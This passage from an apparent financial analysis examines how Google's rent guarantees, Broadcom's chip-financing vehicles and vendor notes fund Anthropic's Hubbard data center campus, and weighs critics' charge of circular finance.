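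The bonds differ in more than who pays the rent. Cipher was making its third sale in four months, so investors already knew the company. Its lease requires Amazon to pay rent for the full term, plus running costs such as taxes and insurance. Amazon can't leave early just because it no longer needs the space. Cipher also repays its debt according to how much cash the project earns, while most such bonds have a fixed schedule. Fleet's tenant has signed for more than 16 years. Hubbard is larger than any of these projects and has its own gas plant, which could raise its rate even with Google's support.

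When a company sells its bonds can affect its interest rate more than who its tenant is. Applied Digital's rate fell three points between November 2025 and June 2026. On $14 billion, that drop would save $420 million a year, four times as much as the difference in rates between the two June bonds. Nexus could lose the whole benefit of the guarantee if it sold its bonds when investors were demanding higher rates.

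The table also shows that borrowing with Google's guarantee costs more than borrowing by Google itself. Investors accepted an average of 4.80% on Alphabet's bonds but wanted 6.25% on Meridian's, where Google guarantees the rent. On $14 billion, that difference is about $203 million a year. Alphabet's bonds had an average life of 15 years, against five for Meridian's. Longer bonds usually pay more, so the gap would probably be wider between bonds of the same length. Even with Google's backing, TeraWulf's bonds were rated Ba2 by Moody's and BB by Fitch, two steps below investment grade. Google's name still helped attract buyers, as Bloomberg reported more than $10 billion of orders for the $3.2 billion on sale.

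A guarantee can also let a developer borrow more. Lenders usually want a project's income to exceed its debt payments by a safe margin, and they accept a smaller margin when they trust whoever is paying. The same illustrative campus has $1.4 billion left after running costs and pays 7% interest on its debt. If lenders wanted income of 1.5 times the interest, Nexus could borrow about $13.3 billion. If they accepted 1.25 times because of Google's guarantee, it could borrow $16 billion. The extra $2.7 billion would otherwise have to come from shareholders or more expensive loans.

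Google's support may have mattered more to Nexus for securing the full loan than for lowering the rate. If the banks required that support to complete the financing, the alternative was a smaller loan or none. It is also unclear who keeps any saving from the lower rate. If the rent is fixed, the project's owners, including Google, keep it. If the leases tie the rent to the cost of the debt, some of it goes to Anthropic.

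## Why would Google do this?

Google's main reason is probably to sell more TPUs. To run them, Anthropic needs buildings with a lot of power, and Google's guarantee helps a developer borrow money to build one. Google also owns part of Anthropic, and it may be able to take over the buildings if Anthropic stops paying. Critics call such arrangements circular, because Google is financing a customer for its own chips. Google has not publicly explained why it is backing Hubbard, so the evidence comes from Alphabet's accounts and from unnamed people who described its guarantees in general.

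### Selling the chips

For years Google used its TPUs itself or rented them out through its cloud business. It now also sells whole TPU systems to customers who run them elsewhere. Alphabet began recording revenue from these sales in the second quarter of 2026 and expects most of the revenue from its signed agreements to come in 2027. Its inventory, mainly TPU hardware and consumer devices, grew from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in the first half of 2026.

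Google's main rival in this business is Nvidia, which also uses its finances to help customers buy chips and partners pay for the buildings, according to The Next Web's *Google has promised to pay $44bn of rent*. If Google refused to do the same, a developer with Nvidia's support might offer Anthropic a building sooner, and Google could lose the chip order.

The most direct evidence is a report in The Information, based on interviews with two people with knowledge of Google's decisions. According to 张's *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元*, which relays the report, Google calculates that its future TPU revenue will far exceed its obligations under the guarantees. Shah (2026) attributes the same expectation to company executives.

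That comparison is incomplete, because revenue is not profit and Google pays under a guarantee only after a default. A better test is how likely a default would have to be for Google to lose money on average:

Break-even chance of default = profit from extra TPU sales ÷ loss if the tenant defaults

Suppose Google guarantees $16 billion of rent and could recover half of it by using or subletting the buildings. A default would then cost it $8 billion. If the guarantee brought in $4 billion of extra chip profit, Google would gain on average if the chance of default was below 50%. With $1 billion of extra profit, the limit would be 12.5%. Only sales that depend on the guarantee count, since Anthropic might have bought some of the same chips for another site. Google has not published its profit on TPU sales, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real numbers.

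Many of the guarantees support computing for Anthropic, which makes it hard to separate Google's interest in selling chips from its interest in Anthropic. Google is willing to support another large customer, Crux AI, in much the same way, although it part-owns that one too. Crux AI is a computing venture that Alphabet set up with the investment firm Blackstone. Alphabet owns a minority of it and has promised to guarantee $10.0 billion of its data center payments, Sean reports. Crux AI has also signed a $16.8 billion contract with Alphabet, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

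### The stake in Anthropic

In April 2026 Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. Under the exhibits to Anthropic's registration filing, Google can tie $30 billion of that to revenue targets. Alphabet's June accounts list $20.0 billion promised to a private company if it reaches operational and financial milestones by 2030, but they don't name Anthropic. The $20.0 billion can be loans or equity.

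If that company is Anthropic, Google had probably paid the other $20 billion by the end of June. Alphabet spent $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies and similar holdings in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. If so, some of the $30 billion must have already come due or never depended on the targets.

Google's existing stake in Anthropic has become very valuable on paper. Alphabet made a record profit of $112 billion in the second quarter. *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes that profit to Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX, while the headline of *Alphabet's SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates* (Ortutay, 2026) credits only SpaceX.

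Alphabet's accounts help to separate the two. By June 30 it was reporting its SpaceX shares, worth $94.1 billion, separately from its private holdings. It had raised the value of the remaining private holdings by a total of $85.7 billion over the years, and one company made up most of their value. If that company is Anthropic, it probably also accounts for most of the $85.7 billion, though some of the increase dates from before 2026.

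A campus like Hubbard could add to these gains by giving Anthropic the computing power it needs to serve more customers. It could also help Anthropic reach the revenue targets that release more of Google's money. But the stake alone is a weak reason to guarantee the rent. If Google owned 10% of Anthropic and the campus raised the company's value by $50 billion, Google would gain $5 billion and the other shareholders $45 billion, while Google alone carried the risk of the guarantee. The deal makes more sense if Google also earns money from the chips.

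Google is also helping a competitor. Its Gemini models compete with Claude, and the Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If a business chooses Claude over Gemini, Google loses a model customer but can still earn money from Anthropic's spending on chips and cloud computing, and from its own shares in Anthropic. Refusing to help would probably not stop Anthropic from growing, since it could buy from Nvidia instead. Helping Anthropic hurts Google most when chips are scarce, because a TPU that goes to Anthropic cannot run Gemini.

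### Spare buildings and a share of the profits

Google needs more data centers for itself. In June 2026 Alphabet committed about $5.8 billion to a single short-term lease, which under US accounting rules can last no more than a year. By the end of September it had also signed $130.5 billion of longer leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centers and energy infrastructure.

With a guarantee, Google avoids spending its own money to build the campus and might still end up with the buildings. Google spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, 21% more than its operations brought in, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the same period. Another $16 billion for a campus like Hubbard would have raised that quarter's spending by nearly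 a third.

Brinsa, a consultant, argues in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (2026) that Google's guarantee of Anthropic's leases in Kentucky secures rights to computing capacity. But Google gets the space only if Anthropic defaults. If Anthropic failed because customers had moved to Gemini or another rival, the buildings would still be in demand. If it failed because customers were spending less on AI in general, Google might already have too much space. The right to take over the leases therefore makes the guarantee less risky, but it is a poor way to obtain capacity Google needs now.

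The project's profits are a smaller incentive for Google. Its reported 20% share would earn about $39 million in the illustrative year used earlier, while Xinhua reported that Alphabet's operating income was $40.6 billion in the third quarter alone. Even if the share grows in value, it looks more like compensation for Google's risk than its motive for backing the project.

### Google's other guarantees

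Hubbard is part of a program that grew quickly. Alphabet's data center guarantees came to $6.5 billion at the end of September 2025, according to 张, and to $43.8 billion nine months later. Alphabet also guarantees payments for power equipment with long delivery times. edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies* reproduces the figure for the end of 2025, and Sean gives both totals for September 2026.

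| End of | Signed data center guarantees | Power-equipment guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $16.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
| June 2026 | $43.8 billion | $7.6 billion |
| September 2026 | $48.0 billion | $22.8 billion |

The guarantees at Lake Mariner and River Bend and the $1.4 billion guarantee near Colorado City, Texas, add up to $11.6 billion, about a quarter of the June total. Fluidstack is the tenant at all three sites, while Anthropic itself is the tenant at Hubbard. If the Hubbard guarantee is close to the $16 billion estimated earlier, it is larger than the other three combined.

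Sean reports that the data center guarantees sometimes cover a tenant's power bill, so any guarantee of Anthropic's power contracts at Hubbard probably belongs with them. The guarantees in the power-equipment column help suppliers order equipment for Alphabet's own future power contracts.

Alphabet's guarantees total $98.5 billion, including data center guarantees it has promised but not yet signed, Rijo reports. Alphabet had $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, although $80.0 billion of that was SpaceX shares with short-term limits on their sale. It could afford to pay on all the guarantees and is very unlikely to have to pay on them all at once.

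### Why so little of this is on the balance sheet

Alphabet doesn't record the full amount of a guarantee as debt on its balance sheet, because Anthropic owes the rent at Hubbard and Google would owe it only after a default. Alphabet accounts for its data center guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone else defaults, and records what it estimates they will cost.

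At the end of June Alphabet recorded a liability of $815 million for $43.8 billion of guarantees, or about 1.9%. A simple version of the estimate is:

Expected cost = chance of default × amount guaranteed × share Google could not recover

If the chance of default were 5% and 40% of the money were lost in a default, a $16 billion guarantee would have an expected cost of $320 million, or 2% of the amount guaranteed. Alphabet uses more detailed models and has not published the default rates it assumes.

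The liability has grown much faster than the guarantees. At the end of 2025 it was $69 million, or 0.4% of the amount guaranteed. Alphabet recorded only $77 million of the increase since then as a loss on existing contracts. Most of the rest probably came from new guarantees, which would mean that Alphabet valued them at about 2.5% of the amount guaranteed, six times the earlier rate. The new tenants may be riskier, or the contracts may give Google less protection.

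If Anthropic became more likely to default, Alphabet would have to raise its estimate of what the backing would cost, which would reduce Alphabet's profit even before Anthropic missed a payment.

If Anthropic then defaulted and Google took over the leases, the remaining rent would become Google's own lease debt. Ten years of rent at the illustrative $1.6 billion a year would total $16 billion. Accountants discount future payments, and at 3.8%, the average rate on Alphabet's operating leases, the debt would appear as about $13 billion. Alphabet would also record an asset for the right to use the buildings, but would have to reduce its value if it had little use for them.

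Nexus's loans would appear on Alphabet's balance sheet only if Google controlled the project company. Alphabet leaves the data center companies it supports off its balance sheet because it does not direct the activities that matter most to their results. A 20% stake would not normally change that, but US accountants usually treat a stake of that size as significant influence, so Google would probably record its share of the project's profit or loss.

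Alphabet discloses the guarantees in the notes to its accounts, but The Next Web pointed out that investors who look only at its reported debt will miss them.

### The charge of circular finance

In the critics' account, Google invests in Anthropic, which spends some of the money on Google's chips and cloud computing. Google reports that spending as revenue. Google then guarantees Anthropic's rent so that banks will finance buildings for more chips. As Anthropic grows, its shares become more valuable, and Google reports the increase in its stake's value as profit. High profits help Alphabet raise more money from investors, and some of that money can go back to Anthropic.

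Gains on shares in other companies, mainly SpaceX and Anthropic, made up $99.0 billion of Alphabet's $138.8 billion pre-tax profit in the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, Alphabet raised about $50 billion by selling stock and another $56 billion by borrowing.

This can be a serious problem even if every transaction is genuine. Investors usually treat a chip order, a higher share price and a bank loan as three separate signs that a company is doing well, but here Google is behind all three. The loan is especially important because Google's guarantee gives the bank less reason to check Anthropic's finances carefully, so the campus could get built even if no independent lender had confidence in Anthropic.

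Google's losses would also happen at the same time. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a large customer for its chips and cloud, its shares in Anthropic would fall in value, and it would have to pay the rent. The $815 million liability covers only the guarantees. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent faced the same problem after the 1990s boom. They had lent young phone companies money to buy their equipment, and when those companies failed, the makers lost both the loans and the customers.

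### The reply

Google's defenders can answer that Anthropic also gets money from outside the circle, from businesses and individuals who pay to use Claude. Suppose Google invests $10 billion and Anthropic spends all of it on Google's chips. If Anthropic has no customers, Google has only turned its own cash into shares and reported sales. But if customers pay Anthropic enough to cover its chips and rent, the investment let Anthropic buy chips earlier than its own income would have allowed. Anthropic's revenue rose sharply during 2026, which supports this answer, although some of its customers may be start-ups that are also spending investors' money.

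Alphabet's third-quarter results support the defense a little. It lost $8.66 billion on its shares in other companies, yet its operating income rose 30%, according to Xinhua, so Google's main businesses don't depend on paper gains. Google Cloud's revenue roughly doubled to $30.7 billion, but that figure includes any payments from Anthropic, so the growth doesn't prove that the demand came from elsewhere.

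Google also can't choose a higher value for its shares in a private company. Alphabet raises the value only when someone buys the same or similar shares in a transaction it can observe. Other investors' purchases therefore provide some check on the price, though those investors may be counting on Google's continued support.

The claim that TPU revenue will exceed the obligations is harder to judge because it is a forecast from people close to Google. Even if the forecast is right, it bears only on whether the guarantees are a good deal for Google. TPU revenue that Anthropic pays with Google's own investment would count toward the forecast without bringing in outside money.

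The critics are right that some of the money goes in a circle and that this makes Google's risks larger than any one figure suggests. But Google doesn't pay for most people's use of Claude, so the critics are less convincing if they mean that demand for it is mostly artificial. Their argument is stronger about future demand, because some of Alphabet's guarantees last up to 15 years and customers who pay for Claude today may not be paying for it in the 2030s.

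### What evidence would settle it?

The most useful figure would be the share of Anthropic's spending on chips, cloud computing and rent that it can cover with payments from customers, excluding Google and other investors in Anthropic. The charge of circular finance would be much weaker if those payments covered nearly all of the spending for several years, but it would be correct if Anthropic needed new money from Google each year to pay what it owes Google.

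Alphabet could help investors by publishing how much of its revenue comes from companies that it also funds or guarantees. Rijo reports that Alphabet had $567.7 billion of signed business still to deliver at the end of September, including $16.8 billion from Crux AI. Anthropic's share would matter much more than Crux AI's. The 2027 accounts should also show whether the TPU sales arrive as expected, although investors would need to know the profit on those sales to compare them with the cost of the guarantees.

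A large loan for an Anthropic campus without a guarantee from Google or another rich company would also be good evidence, and its interest rate would show how risky lenders consider Anthropic. The high rates on October's debt for an Anthropic-linked project in Norway suggest that such a loan would be expensive.

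## Who pays for the chips?

Anthropic will most likely lease the TPUs at Hubbard through a separate arrangement with Broadcom, which has agreed to accept IOUs for part of Anthropic's chip rent. The chips will probably cost more than the $16 billion that Nexus raised for buildings and power. Anthropic has at least three large chip-financing deals that involve Broadcom, and no known source identifies which of them will supply Hubbard.

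### Why the chips have their own lenders

A data center can earn rent for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones come out. Anthropic's contracts reflect this difference. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that TeraWulf leased Anthropic about 401 MW at a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, for 20 years, while the TPU leases that Epoch AI describes last five years.

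Lenders want to be repaid while the collateral is still worth something. At 7% interest, a $1 billion loan repaid in equal yearly payments costs $94 million a year over 20 years and $244 million a year over five. If a loan on chips ran for 20 years, the collateral would be almost worthless for most of the term. Repaying a building loan in five years instead of 20 would more than double the yearly payments, and the rent would have to rise to match.

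After a default, a chip lender can remove the racks and sell them, but a bank needs someone to take over the building. The two lenders presumably need an agreement on who may enter and remove equipment.

Separate financing also means nobody has to buy the chips years before there is a building for them. *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？* quotes a person familiar with Anthropic's deals as saying that its chip leases start when the data centers are ready. If that holds at Hubbard, a construction delay would also delay the rent on the chips.

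### What would the chips cost?

The price Anthropic pays is secret. Rijo reports that it blacked out the price per pod (a large group of linked chips) in its filing exhibits. The best public figure comes from Broadcom (2026), which announced in June that investors would provide $35 billion for "more than 1 gigawatt" of Anthropic's computing capacity. That is up to $35 million per megawatt, including the networking equipment that connects the chips:

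Chips for 500 MW = 500 × $35 million = $17.5 billion

The cost per megawatt would be lower if the $35 billion buys equipment for much more than 1 GW. Broadcom said the equipment was for sites run by Fluidstack, and the five Fluidstack projects that Epoch AI studied total 1.43 GW. If the $35 billion equipped all five, the cost would be about $24.5 million per megawatt. 张 gives up to $700 billion for 20 GW, which is $35 million per megawatt again, but that is probably the June deal scaled up and not a separate estimate.

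| Computing capacity | Chips at $24.5 million per MW | Chips at $35 million per MW | Reported cost or debt for buildings and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW, the first phase reported in March | $12 billion | $17.5 billion | More than $5 billion |
| 900 MW, estimated from the July plan | $22 billion | $31.5 billion | About $16 billion |

At the higher price, chips for 500 MW would cost slightly more than the whole $16 billion package. But that package seems to pay for a larger campus, so the 900 MW row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the chips would cost roughly 1.4 to 2 times the construction debt. The TPUs that Anthropic installs in late 2027 will be a newer generation, which could cost more per megawatt than those in the June deal.

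The gap would widen over the life of the campus. If Anthropic replaced its chips every five years, it would fill the building with chips three times during a 15-year lease.

### Paying rent with IOUs

Under an agreement that took effect on March 31, 2026, an Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Anthropic can cover some of those fees by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic receives no cash from the notes, Rijo reports, so it can't use them to pay salaries or rent at Hubbard.

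This is vendor financing, in which a seller lends its customer the money to buy its product. Anthropic has committed to pay $125.2 billion over five years for TPU capacity, and the notes could cover about a third of that, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Anthropic would have to find the other $83 billion or so elsewhere.

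The notes carry 9% interest. Anthropic doesn't pay the interest in cash either. Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter, and from then on it earns interest too. The quarterly rate is 2.25% (9% divided by four), so:

Debt after n quarters = original note × 1.0225ⁿ

A $1 billion note would grow to $1.09 billion after one year and $1.56 billion after five. Notes that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a Breach Period carry 13% interest. A $1 billion note of this kind would grow to about $1.90 billion in five years.

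Suppose Anthropic used the whole $42 billion by issuing $2.1 billion of notes at the end of each quarter for five years. This example assumes that the added interest doesn't count toward the $42 billion limit and that Anthropic repays nothing during those five years.

| End of year | Notes issued so far | Interest added so far | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.4 billion | $0.3 billion | $8.7 billion |
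| 2 | $16.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $18.2 billion |
| 3 | $25.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $28.6 billion |
| 4 | $33.6 billion | $6.3 billion | $39.9 billion |
| 5 | $42.0 billion | $10.3 billion | $52.3 billion |

By the end of the fifth year, Anthropic would owe $52.3 billion for chips that were already old. If it then paid nothing for two more years, the debt would reach $62.5 billion. The notes make sense for Anthropic if its revenue grows faster than 9% a year, because the debt then shrinks relative to revenue.

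The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares. Conversion would cancel debt without a cash payment, but existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company. Outsiders can't tell how much smaller, because several of the conversion prices are blacked out. The right to convert is valuable to Broadcom if Anthropic's shares rise, so an ordinary loan to Anthropic on otherwise similar terms would presumably have cost more than 9%.

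Broadcom has some protection because Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for its benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more. KSL also reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, certain defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due at once and limit its use of the notes to pay them. So the notes would help Anthropic through a cash shortage it had planned for, but they might be unavailable in a crisis.

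Anthropic said it didn't expect to issue any notes before its stock market listing. It also disclosed that Broadcom's being both its supplier and its lender creates potential conflicts of interest. A supplier that is owed tens of billions of dollars has a lot of influence over a customer that needs its next generation of chips.

### The company that buys chips and rents them out

The $35 billion financing that Broadcom announced in June instead goes through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to carry out one deal. Apollo, an investment firm, set up the vehicle, which borrows money, buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic gets the chips without directly taking on tens of billions of dollars of debt (The Next Web, 2026). It still owes the lease payments, which must be large enough to repay the vehicle's lenders.

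The vehicle's funding comes in four layers, according to 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting:

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | US Treasury yields plus 1 percentage point | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | None | No |

Banks bought the A1 notes. Buyers of the A2 notes included Athene, Apollo's insurance company, which wants safe, long-term income to match what it owes policyholders. Atlas SP Partners, Apollo's structured finance business, provided the equity and in effect owns the vehicle. Quartz reports that other investors took about half the total debt.

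The vehicle borrows in stages. Epoch AI counts about 16 releases of money, each tied to the installation of more racks. 张 reports that this schedule lowered investors' returns and led some to drop out.

Anthropic's lease payments repay the $34.5 billion debt in full over five years. If the debt is treated as one loan with an average interest rate of about 6%, repaid in equal yearly amounts, the payments would be about $8.2 billion a year. On the same terms, a campus with 900 MW of computing capacity would require up to $7.4 billion a year, more than four times the illustrative $1.6 billion rent used earlier for the Hubbard buildings. Google's guarantee, as Reuters described it, would therefore not cover Anthropic's largest bill at the campus.

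### What if Anthropic returns the chips?

Broadcom backs the A1 and A2 notes by guaranteeing the chips' resale value. If Anthropic stops paying for long enough, the vehicle sells the chips to repay its lenders. If the sale doesn't raise enough to repay the A1 and A2 notes, Broadcom pays the difference.

Suppose Anthropic defaults when the vehicle still owes $20 billion on the A1 and A2 notes and $3 billion on the B notes. If the chips sell for $12 billion, Broadcom pays $8 billion and the B investors get nothing. If the chips sell for $22 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the B investors get back $2 billion of their $3 billion.

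Broadcom's promise is narrower than a rent guarantee, because Broadcom pays only if Anthropic defaults and the chips also sell for too little. But these two events are likely to happen together. Demand for used chips would be weakest if Anthropic failed because customers were spending less on AI, and there would be few buyers because few companies other than Google have software built to run on TPUs. Broadcom could also reduce the value of the old chips by selling better ones.

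Reports differ on the size of Broadcom's promise. The Next Web put it at roughly $31 billion in May, before the deal closed. The two supported layers add up to $30 billion, while Broadcom's June quarterly report gave a maximum of $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. The last two figures may both be right, because Broadcom's exposure rises as the vehicle borrows and falls as Anthropic pays. If Anthropic starts repaying the early releases before the last ones arrive, the senior debt never reaches $30 billion.

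Investors lent to the vehicle without knowing much about Anthropic. 张 relays a Financial Times report that some bidders couldn't see Anthropic's financial data before it filed to go public. The A2 investors accepted 5.75% largely because of Broadcom's promise of support. The B investors, who had no such promise, wanted 8.5%. The 2.75-point gap would come to $660 million a year on the full $24 billion of A2 notes, but Broadcom's support is probably worth less than that because some of the gap reflects the B notes' lower rank. The 8.5% rate is close to the 9% on Broadcom's own notes, and both are well above the 6.25% to 7% that data center developers paid on bonds in June.

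Broadcom took a risk to sell these chips. 张 reports that it had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash in early May, and that its chief executive, Hock Tan, was wary of using its finances this way as recently as March. S&P judged the support mildly negative for Broadcom's credit. Campbell and Pau write in The Information that the support is a bigger gamble for Broadcom than financing customers is for Nvidia, because Broadcom has less money to fall back on.

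### Which arrangement serves Hubbard?

In July Tolomia reported that a "dedicated vendor-financing arrangement" between Anthropic and Broadcom would cover the chips at Hubbard. The description doesn't identify the contract.

It is unlikely to mean the $35 billion vehicle. Broadcom said the vehicle's chips would go to Fluidstack's sites from mid-2026, while Anthropic is renting Hubbard directly from Nexus, and the first building there is due in October 2027. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) lists Texas among the reported locations for the vehicle's chips, along with New York, Louisiana and Indiana. But Fluidstack has its own sites in Texas, so this is very weak evidence that the chips are going to Hubbard.

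The agreement for $42 billion of notes fits much better. It is vendor financing in the strict sense, and Broadcom and Anthropic had signed it before the July report. It is also part of a partnership that gives Anthropic several gigawatts of new TPU capacity from 2027. But the notes could cover only about a third of the rent across the whole TPU lease. If they cover the same share at Hubbard, Anthropic must pay the rest of the rent there in cash.

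Someone also has to finance the making of the chips before Anthropic has paid much rent on them. In October a group of lenders agreed to provide $63 billion to do this, according to *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, another Reuters report carried by KSL. A new financing vehicle will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. At $35 million per megawatt, the money would equip about 1.8 GW, twice the estimated computing capacity at Hubbard. The timing fits Hubbard, but the report doesn't name the campus, and the deal came three months after reporters had linked Hubbard to Broadcom.

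Senior debt makes up about $43.5 billion of the new funding, or 69%. In the June deal, the layers Broadcom supported made up 85%. If Broadcom is supporting only the senior debt again, other investors are bearing a larger share of the risk than they did in June. But the dollar value of Broadcom's promises is growing quickly, and Moody's has warned that several such deals in a short period would increase the risk to Broadcom.

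The October vehicle and the $42 billion of notes may be parts of the same plan. The vehicle's lenders will want cash, which notes from Anthropic would not provide. Broadcom could pay the vehicle in cash and take the notes itself, but no known report describes how the vehicle and the notes are connected.

If the October vehicle supplies Hubbard, Morgan Stanley will have arranged debt for both the buildings and the machines inside them. It leads the banks lending to Nexus, and it is arranging the new vehicle's senior debt with Bank of America and Citi. Apollo (2026) names Morgan Stanley as Broadcom's lead adviser on the June deal. The bank therefore probably knows more than most lenders about how Anthropic's obligations relate to one another, but it also earns fees when each deal goes ahead.

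## How does Hubbard fit into Anthropic's computing supply?

Hubbard is the largest known site that Anthropic leases directly from a developer, but it will supply only a small part of the company's computing power. According to *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has committed to rent or lease about 15 GW in the coming years. Hubbard would provide about 3% of that if it has 500 MW of computing capacity, or 6% if it has 900 MW.

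### Three ways to get computing power

The first way is to pay a cloud company to run Anthropic's models, with the company providing the building, electricity, chips and staff. Anthropic must spend at least $276.2 billion with three cloud companies over roughly seven to ten years, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Google's minimum is the largest, at $121.3 billion, followed by Amazon's at $110.0 billion and Microsoft's at $44.9 billion. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it owes the difference. Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the problem, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

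The second way is to rent a whole cluster, a large group of linked chips, from another owner. SpaceX is the biggest supplier, with up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity through 2029. Zinner reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. From early 2027 either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic may not spend the full amount.

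A cluster deal can put several companies between Anthropic and the building. In Nueces County, Texas, Hut 8 is developing a data center, Nvidia reportedly holds the lease, and the cloud company Lambda will sell the computing to Anthropic for $35 billion, according to a Reuters report in BIC Magazine.

The third way is to lease a building and arrange the chips separately. Anthropic calls this Anthropic Direct, although contractors operate the sites for it, Global Data Center Hub reports. At its campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, for example, TeraWulf expects to spend $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion on buildings and site infrastructure, and Anthropic expects to spend about $10 billion on computing equipment, according to *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*, a document in the files of Kentucky's utility regulator. TeraWulf will have about 95 employees there, and Anthropic will have its own.

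Hubbard belongs in this third group. Nexus is providing the buildings and the power plant, Anthropic holds the leases, and the TPUs come through Broadcom. It is unclear who will run the machines day to day, but Fluidstack is an obvious candidate because it already does this for Anthropic elsewhere.

At some Fluidstack sites, Anthropic's arrangement falls between renting a cluster and leasing a building. Parekh reports that Fluidstack will lease and operate a Hut 8 campus in St. Francisville, Louisiana, while Anthropic supplies the TPUs. Anthropic controls the chips there, but Fluidstack owes Hut 8 the rent.

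### What does a direct lease save?

A building lease looks much cheaper than a cluster because it doesn't include chips. This table divides the reported value of four contracts by their length and computing capacity.

| Contract | What Anthropic rents | Value and term | Capacity | Average yearly cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale, West Virginia | Cluster | $45 billion, 6 years | 460 MW | $16.3 million |
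| Volta, Norway | Cluster | $10 billion, 6 years | 133 MW | $12.5 million |
| TeraWulf, Kentucky | Building | $19 billion, 20 years | 401 MW | $2.4 million |
| Riot, Rockdale, Texas | Building | $9.1 billion, 20 years | 191 MW | $2.4 million |

The Nscale figures come from The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*, the Volta figures from Forkast, and the Kentucky figures from Techzine's *TeraWulf signs AI mega-deal with Anthropic*. The Rockdale figures come from *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease* by Foley & Lardner, the law firm that worked for Riot. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, similarly estimates $16 million for a cluster and $2 million for a building with power.

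A fair comparison has to add chips and electricity to the cost of a direct lease. Chips would cost roughly $5.8 million to $8.2 million per megawatt a year on the terms of Broadcom's June financing. Electricity would add about $0.5 million at $50 per megawatt-hour, a typical wholesale price, assuming the site draws 1.2 MW for every megawatt that reaches the computers.

Direct lease = $2.4 million + $5.8 to $8.2 million + $0.5 million = $8.7 to $11.1 million per megawatt per year

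That is between a third and a half less than the Nscale price. On 900 MW, the saving would be $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion a year. The estimate leaves out staff, repairs and the operator's fee. Nscale's price is also for Nvidia chips, which may do either more work per megawatt than TPUs or less. Compared with Volta's price, the saving would be much smaller.

The direct approach may save almost nothing compared with the best cloud prices. Christian Okoye of the research firm Occam Edge estimated that chips for the Louisiana campus, which has 245 MW of usable computing capacity, would cost about $200 million a month at a cloud provider's long-term rates, according to Parekh. That is $9.8 million per megawatt a year, within the range for a direct lease. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects the direct approach to bring "long-term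 economic advantages", but based on these numbers, it seems to have other reasons too.

The Kentucky and Rockdale leases also give a rough idea of the rent at Hubbard, which nobody has published. At $2.4 million per megawatt, 900 MW would cost about $2.1 billion a year, compared with the $1.6 billion used as an illustration in earlier sections. That would give the lenders a larger margin of safety than the earlier examples suggest. The rent could be higher still if it also covers the gas plant, though Anthropic probably pays for the plant through its separate power contracts.

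### Control, speed and a longer commitment

Anthropic's cloud suppliers are also its competitors. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from what it buys, Forlini reports. Leasing its own building at Hubbard makes Anthropic less dependent on Google's cloud, and it won't have to compete with a cloud company's other customers for space there. But it will still depend on Google itself, which helped design the chips, guarantees the payments and may own about 20% of the project.

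Leasing early also lets Anthropic reserve space before it decides which chips to install. The company uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Global Data Center Hub points out that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it opens. This flexibility matters less at Hubbard, where Anthropic already plans to use TPUs.

Speed is probably the bigger attraction. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently want more computing than it has, and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. Opening the 245 MW Louisiana site one month early could bring in an extra $1.3 billion of revenue, according to estimates Parekh cites. At the same rate, a month of 900 MW would bring in about $4.8 billion. This estimate is generous because it assumes that every chip serves paying customers rather than training new models. Even a fraction of that revenue would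 help explain why Anthropic chose a first-time developer that could bring its own power.

In return, Anthropic takes on longer commitments and more responsibility. Its minimum cloud commitments run for at most ten years, but some of its power and building contracts last 20. If a new generation of chips arrived late, Anthropic would still owe rent on the space.

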